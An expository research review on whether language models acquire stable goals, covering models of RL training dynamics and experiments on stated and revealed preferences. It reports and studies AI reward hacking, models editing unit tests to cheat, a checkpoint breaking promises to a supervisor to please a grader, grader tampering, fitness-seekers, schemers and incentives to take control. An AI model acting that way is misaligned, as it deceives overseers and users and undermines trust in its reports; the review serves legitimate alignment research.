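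They also prove that when the effect of each action is certain, as in this race, retraining is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Ten rounds of conditioning give the same first choice as conditioning the original model once on ten successes from the same route. The ridge then has a weight of 1/2, because half of the original runners avoid the chasm and always succeed. The forest has a weight of (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.06. In a third description, the policy's current probabilities become part of the reward, so a reward originally given only at the finish spreads back along the course. The runner then has something like intermediate goals, all derived from finishing the race.

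In this model, training pushes the agent toward coherence under each assigned goal separately. If we retrained the warehouse agent on one race for red crates and another for blue ones, its choices on red days would become consistent with each other, and so would its choices on blue days. But the calculation never compares success in one race with success in the other, so the agent would not acquire a common aim.

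A policy that stored its choices for each goal separately would behave exactly like this. A neural network uses many of the same weights for every goal, so training on one task can change what it does on another. For example, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models trained on a corpus of games in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. In one reinforcement learning run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

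Improvement also depends on which actions the model tries. Before reinforcement learning, the models split their choices between key and hammer much as their corpus did. When the corpus showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs in one setting learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, training strengthened the existing habit. Similarly, the runner in the mountain race would learn nothing about the ridge if the original model never took the upper branch.

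### One motive behind many tasks

If training on one task affects others, a way of thinking that helps with many tasks might spread faster than skills that help with only one. Reward-seeking, or acting to satisfy whatever grades the behaviour, is an obvious candidate because every training task has a grader.

Evolutionary biology offers an equation for how a trait spreads. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of it, the Price equation, for language models in reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait z as

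Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the weight that selection gives to each individual and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task involve reasoning about the score. These succeed 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and each attempt's weight is its chance of success. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 and the average weight is 0.53, so the trait's share rises by about 5 percentage points, to 15%.

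Under the equation, a trait can spread if it merely correlates with success. Reasoning about the score might not improve an attempt and still spread because the attempts that contain it also happen to be more careful. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and they found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes in language models trained with a common reinforcement-learning method. A trait that appears in no attempts has no covariance with success, so selection cannot amplify it.

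*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to training on many tasks at once. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of environments and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training environment without representing reward. However, researchers have seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in practice.

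The model sorts each attempt into one of two types, depending on whether it involves reward-seeking reasoning. Attempts without it rely on a local skill, meaning know-how for the task at hand. Four kinds of quantity matter:

- the probability p that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning;
- the success rates of the two types, a with reward-seeking and b without it;
- the learnability of each, or how quickly it changes with training;
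- the transfer of each from one environment to another.

A simplified version shows how selection works. In one environment, the average reward is J = p·a + (1 − p)·b. Training adjusts p through its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), in whichever direction raises J:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Reward-seeking spreads as long as its success rate, a, is higher than the local skill's success rate, b. When the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, p, is small, it grows at a rate of about p²(a − b), so reward-seeking spreads very slowly at first. Meanwhile, both patterns improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often it is used. Since both can reach perfect success, the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If it does, a − b falls to zero and training no longer favors reward-seeking.

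In a single environment, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can beat the local skill in two ways. It can start out more successful, provided that the local skill does not improve too fast, or it can start level and improve fast enough to pull ahead.

Additional environments help reward-seeking if it transfers between them. Suppose the gap in success rates is 0.2 and lasts for 500 units of training time in each environment before the local skill closes it. Suppose also that an update to z in one environment moves z in each of the others by 10% as much, while local skills do not transfer. With N environments, reward-seeking becomes dominant roughly when

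(1 + 0.1(N − 1)) × 0.2 × 500 ≥ 1/p₀

where p₀ is its starting probability. If p₀ is 1 in 100, one environment is enough. If it is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 90 environments, and if it is 1 in 10,000, about 990. A less likely motive can therefore still take over if training is varied enough. The full model in *Physics of RL* also has such a boundary, which is close to a straight line when both the starting probability and the number of environments are on logarithmic scales.

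The post then simulates environments that differ in their starting skills and learnabilities, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again increases with variety, but this result depends mostly on the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skills. The post also assumes that practice at one type of attempt never improves the other, which it calls unrealistic, and it advises against taking the details too seriously. It proposes testing the idea on language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer.

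Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out other limits. The model includes no penalty for learning a skill. If reward-seeking works in each environment only by using the local skill, a system might do better to learn that skill and skip the reasoning about reward. Arithmetic and careful attention to the instruction are also useful across many tasks, so generality is not unique to reward-seeking. If every grader rewards exactly what the operator asks for, an agent that wants to carry out the instruction can be as successful as one that wants a high score, and can transfer as well between tasks. A variety of tasks then favours some general motive, but not reward-seeking in particular.

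Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general way to measure such pressures. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training pipelines. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. Such measurements could also test qualitative arguments about which traits training favours.

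### When two motives earn the same reward

A toy model from the research group Geodesic deals with motives that are equally successful. It has a single task, so it cannot show what variety does. The policy gives each option i a probability π_i, and training changes the option's underlying parameter θ_i at the rate

dθ_i/dt = π_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward. If options A and B both earn r, it follows that

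d/dt ln(π_A / π_B) = (π_A − π_B)(r − r̄)

Whichever option starts out more likely therefore grows relative to the other for as long as r exceeds the average. Suppose 30% of the warehouse agent's attempts come from a motive to follow the instruction, 10% come from a motive to score well, and 60% fail. If both motives always succeed, the first grows relative to the second, even though both get the same score. If they start out equally likely, chance in the first few attempts can decide which one ends up more likely.

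Geodesic simulates a similar case, in which an aligned and a misaligned motive lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two look identical throughout training, but only those that start with more of the aligned motive behave well outside it. A developer could not tell these runs apart from the rewards alone, just as one could not tell the plain policy from the collector using the tests.

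A favourable start offers less protection when the rewards differ. In another simulation, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard for the agent, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns to work honestly. But under the model's idealised training, it switches to cheating if training continues long enough.

The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions:

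| Model | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and Douglas | The policy has one fixed goal and learns from its own attempts | Its choices come to fit its later choices under that goal |
| *Physics of RL* | Reward-seeking has an advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as local skills | It becomes dominant if training is varied enough |
| Geodesic | Two motives earn the same reward on one task | The one that starts out more common wins |

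For an instructed agent, the important quantity is how often the grader and the instruction disagree. The agent's initial mix of motives matters most when they agree. If the grader can be fooled, a motive to score well gets more reward than a motive to obey, and varied training can spread it from tasks with faulty grading to tasks with sound grading. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, adds that a reward both improves the skill behind a behaviour and reinforces the motivation that led to it, so developers should ask which of the two a change in training will affect.

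### Fitness-seeking

A successful motive might be directed at something other than reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines fitness-seekers as a wider category of AIs that want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection. A motive is fit if acting on it causes the motive to keep influencing the AI's behaviour after training. Redwood describes several kinds of fitness-seeker.

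A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, which consists of all the actions that share a reward. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about what reinforces its current action. In basic reinforcement learning this is the return, the sum of the rewards from that point on, each discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

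Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case the two kinds behave the same way. A deployment-influence seeker acts to get developers to select it for use, and will give up reward now if that makes selection more likely.

Redwood Research thinks that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are other kinds of fitness-seeking. Each is a simple goal that applies in every context, so training can reinforce it in many circumstances. None of them requires reasoning that training never uses. A schemer pursues fitness only as a means to some long-term goal, so it must also reason that it should stop pursuing fitness if another strategy would serve that goal better. Training might weaken this unused reasoning and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

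An AI could also do equally well in training with a patchwork of narrower motives. In a related account of how training selects motivations, Redwood Research gives the example of a motivation to follow every opening bracket in code with a closing one. An AI can have many such motivations without a coherent long-term goal. The account predicts an AI's motivations from how strongly each one leads to its own selection and how likely it was to arise before selection is taken into account. Fitness-seekers, schemers and patchworks can all be close to maximally fit, so which of them training produces depends on how likely each was to arise before selection, as in Geodesic's model.

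### Whether a score is an aim or an instruction

Suppose the operator asks for the red crate, but a fault in the grading camera gives full marks for the blue one. An agent that follows instructions fetches the red crate, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker that knows about the fault fetches the blue one. The next day the operator asks for the blue crate and the camera gives full marks for the red one, so the reward-seeker fetches the red one.

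This agent has no lasting preference for either colour. If outcomes are defined only by what the gripper holds, its utility function depends on the grader, just as an obedient agent's depends on the operator. It uses the operator's words only as evidence of what the grader will reward.

If the score itself is part of the outcome, one function fits every day, because a higher score is always better. The aim is then unconditional, meaning it stays the same whatever the instruction, but it covers only one episode. On Monday the agent cares about Monday's score, and on Tuesday about Tuesday's. If one week had a better Monday and another a better Tuesday, the agent would rank them differently on the two days, so no single ranking of whole weeks represents its preferences on both. On Monday it would not give up any of that day's score to protect its weights or improve its later scores.

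A reward-on-the-episode seeker has no use for later episodes, so the goal-guarding story does not apply to it. It can still be dangerous within an episode, because its combined utility function gives it incentives to do things like obtain an easier task or tamper with the grader. To detect such an agent, Redwood Research suggests honestly offering an AI control over its own training inside an isolated container. A pure reward-on-the-episode seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if this meant that developers would never deploy it.

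The length of an episode also affects how ambitious an AI's plans can be. An AI that gets its reward after writing one piece of code has little time for anything ambitious. An AI that treats its whole deployment as a single episode keeps one aim through thousands of instructions, and taking control could become the best way to secure a high reward.

A deployment-influence seeker comes much closer to having an unconditional utility function. Like the warehouse agent that obeys so that its operators will not replace it, it wants an outcome beyond the current task and follows instructions to achieve it. Redwood Research warns that developers could produce such agents by accident. If they notice reward-seeking and train against it, they may select for motives that survive this training better. Coherence across instructions would then result from attempts to remove a less coherent motive, without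 any money pump.

Not every definition of reward-seeking implies bad behaviour. The discussion of *Physics of RL* allows that a reward-seeker with no grader present might ask what a good grader would reward and then act perfectly well. Redwood Research also considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment, where there may be no reward, though the reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training.

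One experiment suggests that a motive to score well can depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot and was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks without hacking or grading. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Signs of grading determined which aim this model pursued, much as an instruction would.

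## Experiments on language models given different goals

An experiment on this question has to change the instructed goal and look at the choices the instructions leave open. Watching a model follow its instructions does not distinguish the plain policy from the collector, because both fetch the red crate when asked.

Suppose a developer gives the warehouse agent three jobs: sweeping the floor, counting the stock and testing the lights. None of the instructions mentions crates, but during each job the agent repeatedly has to choose which of two crates to keep near its charger, from a set of red, blue and green ones. If its choices fit the same ranking of colours in all three jobs, an unconditional preference would explain them. (Three rankings picked at random would all agree only one time in 36.) If they fit a different ranking in each job, the agent is coherent only relative to its goals.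 If they form a cycle within one job, it isn't coherent even relative to that goal. The developer could also test whether the agent gives anything up for its favourite colour, since a ranking it never sacrifices anything for may have little influence on what it does.

Most experiments on language models do only part of this. Some vary the goal and others carefully measure a ranking under a single instruction.

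### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed what models believed about their grader. They wanted to distinguish models that pursue a high score from models that do what their developers intend, two kinds of model that behave the same way when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

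To make the models believe the grader had a particular preference, the researchers trained them further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated the preference as fact. They did not just state it in the prompt because models often disbelieve such statements or recognise them as a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

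Changing one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns what the grader rewards might infer that users want it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two opposed preferences at once. One copy learned that the grader wants a feature f and users want its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often f appears:

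Gap = rate of f (grader wants f, users want not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, users want f)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if neither belief makes a difference. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of the rates themselves, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The experiments used three features of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They covered four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies.

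The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party the grader opposed. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the growth was not simply due to the models becoming more responsive to any authority they read about. The trend was weaker on some evaluations. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and users had shifted in the grader's favour.

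They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and it can finish the job only by using that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
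|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. The late copy that believed finishing is rewarded broke the promise 87% of the time, close to the checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so that belief hardly changed its behaviour. The belief that honesty is rewarded almost stopped it from breaking promises. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than before, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

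To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure always identified the party each version was trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model did.

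A further test used a gpt-oss-120b model from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests that graded it. On one style feature, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training. None of the documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the increases suggest that training had strengthened a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as the particular tricks.

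Højmark and colleagues list several limitations. The trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. A null result would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked. The extra training might also have had unintended effects on the models.

Another concern is that the late checkpoint recalled the invented facts more often. In the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the evaluations, it mentioned them about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only runs in which the model recalled the facts correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten evaluations, so the check is weaker than it sounds.

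### A lasting motive or an implied instruction

The obvious interpretation is that the late checkpoint has acquired a motive to satisfy whatever grades it, whatever the task. That single motive would explain why it breaks promises under one belief and keeps them under the other. The models of training discussed earlier give reasons to expect such a motive to generalize from one task to others.

The model may instead treat the grader's standard as part of its instructions. In much of its training, completing the task meant passing the tests, so it could have learned that on coding tasks the grader's criteria are the real request and everything else is secondary. It would then be following an implied instruction but giving it too much authority, as an assistant would if it wrongly put a user's request above the developer's.

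The documents state that users and developers want the opposite of what the grader prefers. This rules out the most innocent explanation for the model satisfying the grader, that it takes the grader's preference as evidence of what users or developers want. The model sometimes recognised the conflict. In one transcript that the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, described its plan as deception, and carried it out because it expected a grader to check that the tests passed. In another, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gave an even number.

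However, a model that ranked the grader as its highest authority could produce the same transcripts. The two interpretations make different predictions only about choices that Højmark and colleagues did not offer. A model with a lasting motive to satisfy graders might give something up to get an easier task or a more lenient grader. A model that obeys an implied instruction would have no reason to make that trade, just as an agent that plans only for its current goal gains nothing from being given an easier one later.

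The second warehouse agent, which follows instructions so that its operators won't replace it, would also show a large gap if it believed that graders decide which models to replace. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another objective. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a large gap on coding tasks does not imply a large gap in ordinary conversation.

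On any of these interpretations, the experiment is evidence that the model has no fixed preference among the outcomes that were varied. The same checkpoint prefers double or single quotation marks, and honesty or a finished task, depending on what it believes about the grader. How it responds to the grader stays the same, and that could be either an aim or a rule for reading instructions.

### Utility functions fitted to stated preferences

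Other researchers have looked for a stable ranking directly, by asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

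They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. The better one set of means and variances predicts choices that played no part in the fitting, the more coherent the preferences are on this measure.

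Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cyclic. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

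One result bears on whether models would protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. More capable models ranked reversals of their stronger preferences lower. The researchers say this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness and find that more capable models answer more consistently. But requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" leaves no option for a preferential gap, and an even split in its answers could mean either a gap or indifference.

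A more basic limit is that every question gives the model the same instruction, to say which outcome is preferable. In terms of the warehouse agent example, the experiment measures one row of the table. It shows that large models have something close to a coherent goal-relative utility function when asked to state preferences, but it cannot show whether the same function governs their choices in other tasks.

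Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompt by translating the questions into seven languages, changing the punctuation and labels, rephrasing the request, and placing the questions after long records of unrelated software work. They report results for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. The variations are frames in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, because they change how the request is presented but not the request itself. We should expect a model that is coherent relative to one goal to pass such tests.

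### The same outcomes in different tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but varied the task. Five language models chose between every pair of 50 outcomes, which covered human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own future. Each model chose under five conditions: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no stated task. The models could reason at some length before choosing, and each made 122,500 choices in total.

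The order of outcomes stayed nearly the same across conditions. The average rank correlation between two conditions was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that models agree on the broadest comparisons, such as ranking saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt. Still, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two conditions. World events such as nuclear war moved least, and outcomes involving animals and human lives moved most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other conditions.

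Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. Mazeika and colleagues had reported such rates as properties of a model, for instance that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero in every condition and compared the ratios between the utilities of other outcomes. These ratios are comparable across conditions because the zero point is fixed and differences in scale cancel out. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs changed far more, but the median is more reliable because a tiny change in utility can double a ratio when one of the outcomes is worth almost nothing.

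Ordinary variation in wording had less effect. In a companion study, models ranked countries on traits such as having better "vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found that models' decisions can be robust to wording, with decisions in concrete scenarios varying by 2.5% across rewritten prompts, compared with 9.3% for answers to a questionnaire about values.

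One can read these results as showing a partial unconditional preference, if a model counts as preferring one outcome to another only when it does so in all five conditions. The resulting ranking doesn't depend on the task, but it omits any pair of outcomes on which the conditions disagree. It presumably ranks nuclear war below owing a dollar and leaves out many comparisons between good causes. This resembles the set of utility functions that decision theorists use for incomplete preferences, with one function for each task. The warehouse agent's two functions had almost nothing in common because its instructions were about the outcomes it ranked, whereas an instruction to write a news article has no bearing on whether nuclear war is bad.

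The changes in ranking may not show that the model's values depend on the task. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would write, and in the video script it speaks as the presenter. In that case the instruction partly determines the choice, and the model is following the instruction. A better experiment would use tasks that give no hint about which outcome suits them, just as sweeping the floor gives no hint about which colour the crates should be.

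### Cycles that noise does not explain

Preferences can also be incoherent within one task. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for preference cycles in seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared every pair of items within each of four sets of 50, choosing which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, or which isotope has the longer half-life.

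Their test uses the usual assumption that a model has one ranking and that its answers add random noise to it. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, then when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly all the models broke this rule more often than expected by chance. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

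Some accounts based on a single ranking are still consistent with this result. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between outcomes. If choices involving C are much noisier than the rest, one ranking can make A beat B 98% of the time, B beat C 60% of the time, and A beat C only 69% of the time. These rates break the rule without forming a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) includes a weaker test that allows for such cases, requiring only that the higher-ranked of two moral principles win at least half the time.

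Some of the choices in Chawla and colleagues' data fail even the weaker test. The model gpt-oss-20b usually had the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking with independent, normally distributed noise produces that pattern, even if some outcomes are much noisier than others.

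Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each coherent, and draws one at random for each answer. The pooled answers can then form a cycle, as a company board's majority votes can. An observer who sees the warehouse agent's choices but doesn't know its instructions has a similar problem, although in this proposal the equivalent of the instruction is hidden inside the model.

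A mixture of this kind often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B's choices required one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The different rankings do not necessarily express different values. OLMo 3 7B's choices required nearly five for the populations of US cities, a question with one correct answer, so those rankings may be competing rules of thumb. The method also became less reliable in the researchers' checks on artificial data once there were five rankings to recover. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

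The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* is compatible with this. Its outcomes ranged from a kayak to an asteroid impact, so most comparisons were easy, while a set of 50 jokes contains many pairs that are hard to rank. *Utility Engineering* also included larger models than Chawla and colleagues tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles in choices between economic portfolios. Its transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000 for the OpenAI models.

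The same study also found that some models gave lopsided answers when the two options were identical, because they favoured one position. Most of these experiments swap the order of the options and average the answers. This removes the bias from the results but can also hide it, because a model that always answers "A" will look indifferent between every pair of options.

### Whether a ranking affects the work

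A stated ranking matters more if the model acts on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and carry out the one they chose. The instructions left the choice open, but the models still showed marked preferences. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences.

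All 20 models shared many preferences. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. A model typically had a 97% chance of choosing the most popular kind of question over the least popular. Wang and colleagues point out that training does not obviously explain some of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

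These preferences are more likely to be unconditional than a ranking of kayaks and asteroids, because they concern the model's own work and could affect it during any task. A model that dislikes tedium might cut corners whenever an instruction leaves room to do so. But the experiment tested which tasks the models chose and did not measure how well they worked on tasks they would have turned down.

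*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models do better work when the consequence is an outcome they prefer. The researchers first measured how each model ranked outcomes, then gave it tasks with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the consequence. Other language models judged the work without knowing which consequence was used. The high-ranked outcomes did not lead to better work. The researchers added comparisons to check that the tasks left room for improvement, that the judges could detect it, and that consequences described in this way could affect the model at all.

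The second warehouse agent would behave differently, because it obeys only because it prefers the blue crate. A model whose ranking predicts its answers but not its effort is more like someone who can say which of two films is better without wanting to see either. This result applies to the consequences and tasks in that experiment. A model might still act on its ranking when the choice itself brings about the outcome, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

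Researchers have also measured how much money a model could lose through incoherent beliefs, rather than incoherent preferences. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected related share-price forecasts from 15 models and calculated how much a trader could earn with certainty by betting against the inconsistencies. For gpt-oss-120b, the average profit was about 0.2% of the money staked, or $21 on $10,000, and the profit was at least 1% in 6 of 100 cases. These profits are small, which fits Bales's suggestion that an agent can survive a good deal of incoherence if the losses are minor. The results don't show whether the same model would pay for a cycle of crate swaps.

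### Instructions that fade during long tasks

The experiments so far use short tasks, in which the instruction is still recent. An underlying aim might appear only later, as the instruction's influence weakens. *Technical Report* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, studies this as goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. They compared each agent with a neutral baseline in two situations. In one, the environment presented competing goals. In the other, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its own. For example, a warehouse agent might have to charge its battery before fetching crates, and it would show drift if it kept charging when it should have been fetching.

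Arike and colleagues found that every agent they tested drifted further from its goal in settings that required it to adapt over a long period and put it under adversarial pressure. The agents differed greatly in how well they kept to their goals. In looking for the mechanism, the researchers found evidence that agents become more prone to matching patterns as the record of their past actions grows, so an agent that has done the same thing many times tends to do it again.

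Drift of this kind is a failure to stay coherent relative to the instructed goal. It would be evidence of an unconditional utility function only if agents with different instructions drifted towards the same outcomes. One could test this by instructing one copy of an agent to collect red crates and another to collect blue, then exposing both to the same pressure. If both ended up collecting blue crates, they might share an aim that the instructions had been suppressing. If each drifted towards whatever it had recently been doing, it would be more likely that the instruction had stopped guiding the agent and no particular goal had replaced it. The evidence about pattern-matching favours the second explanation.

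The same caution applies to more dramatic failures. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study of how context can undermine an agent's goals, cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending machine business. Even capable models can fail catastrophically during runs of more than 20 million tokens. An agent that bankrupts its business has stopped serving its instructions, but its failures are evidence of a rival goal only if they regularly bring about some other outcome.

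Long tasks also make it harder to say what the instruction is. An agent that drops its old goal because the operator changed the request is obeying, but one that drops it because a supplier's email contained a new request may be drifting, or may have mistaken the supplier for someone with authority. A drift score therefore depends on which messages the experimenter counts as instructions.

### What choices alone can establish

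Choices can refute a proposed utility function, as they did for a fixed ranking of coding styles, but they are much less useful for confirming one. If a model made the same choices under a hundred different instructions that left those choices open, it might have one aim that covers them all. It might also have a hundred separate habits that training happened to shape in the same way, or be responding to something all the prompts share, such as looking like a test.

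Højmark and colleagues found that when the prompt stated a conflict between the grader and users, GPT-5.5 recognised the set-up as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Another model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Judged only by their final answers, both models would have been counted as serving users. Good results on obvious tests reveal less about models' aims as the models become more capable.

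Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity as it read about each outcome. In the larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but the same would be true of a model that could merely predict which answer it was about to give.

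Intervening on a model's internal activity is more informative. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader and suppressed it during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was influencing its behaviour. A similar intervention could test for an unconditional utility function. Researchers would need to find a representation that ranks outcomes, alter it, and check whether the choices left open by the model's instructions shift in the same direction across many unrelated instructions, including some with no hint of grading.
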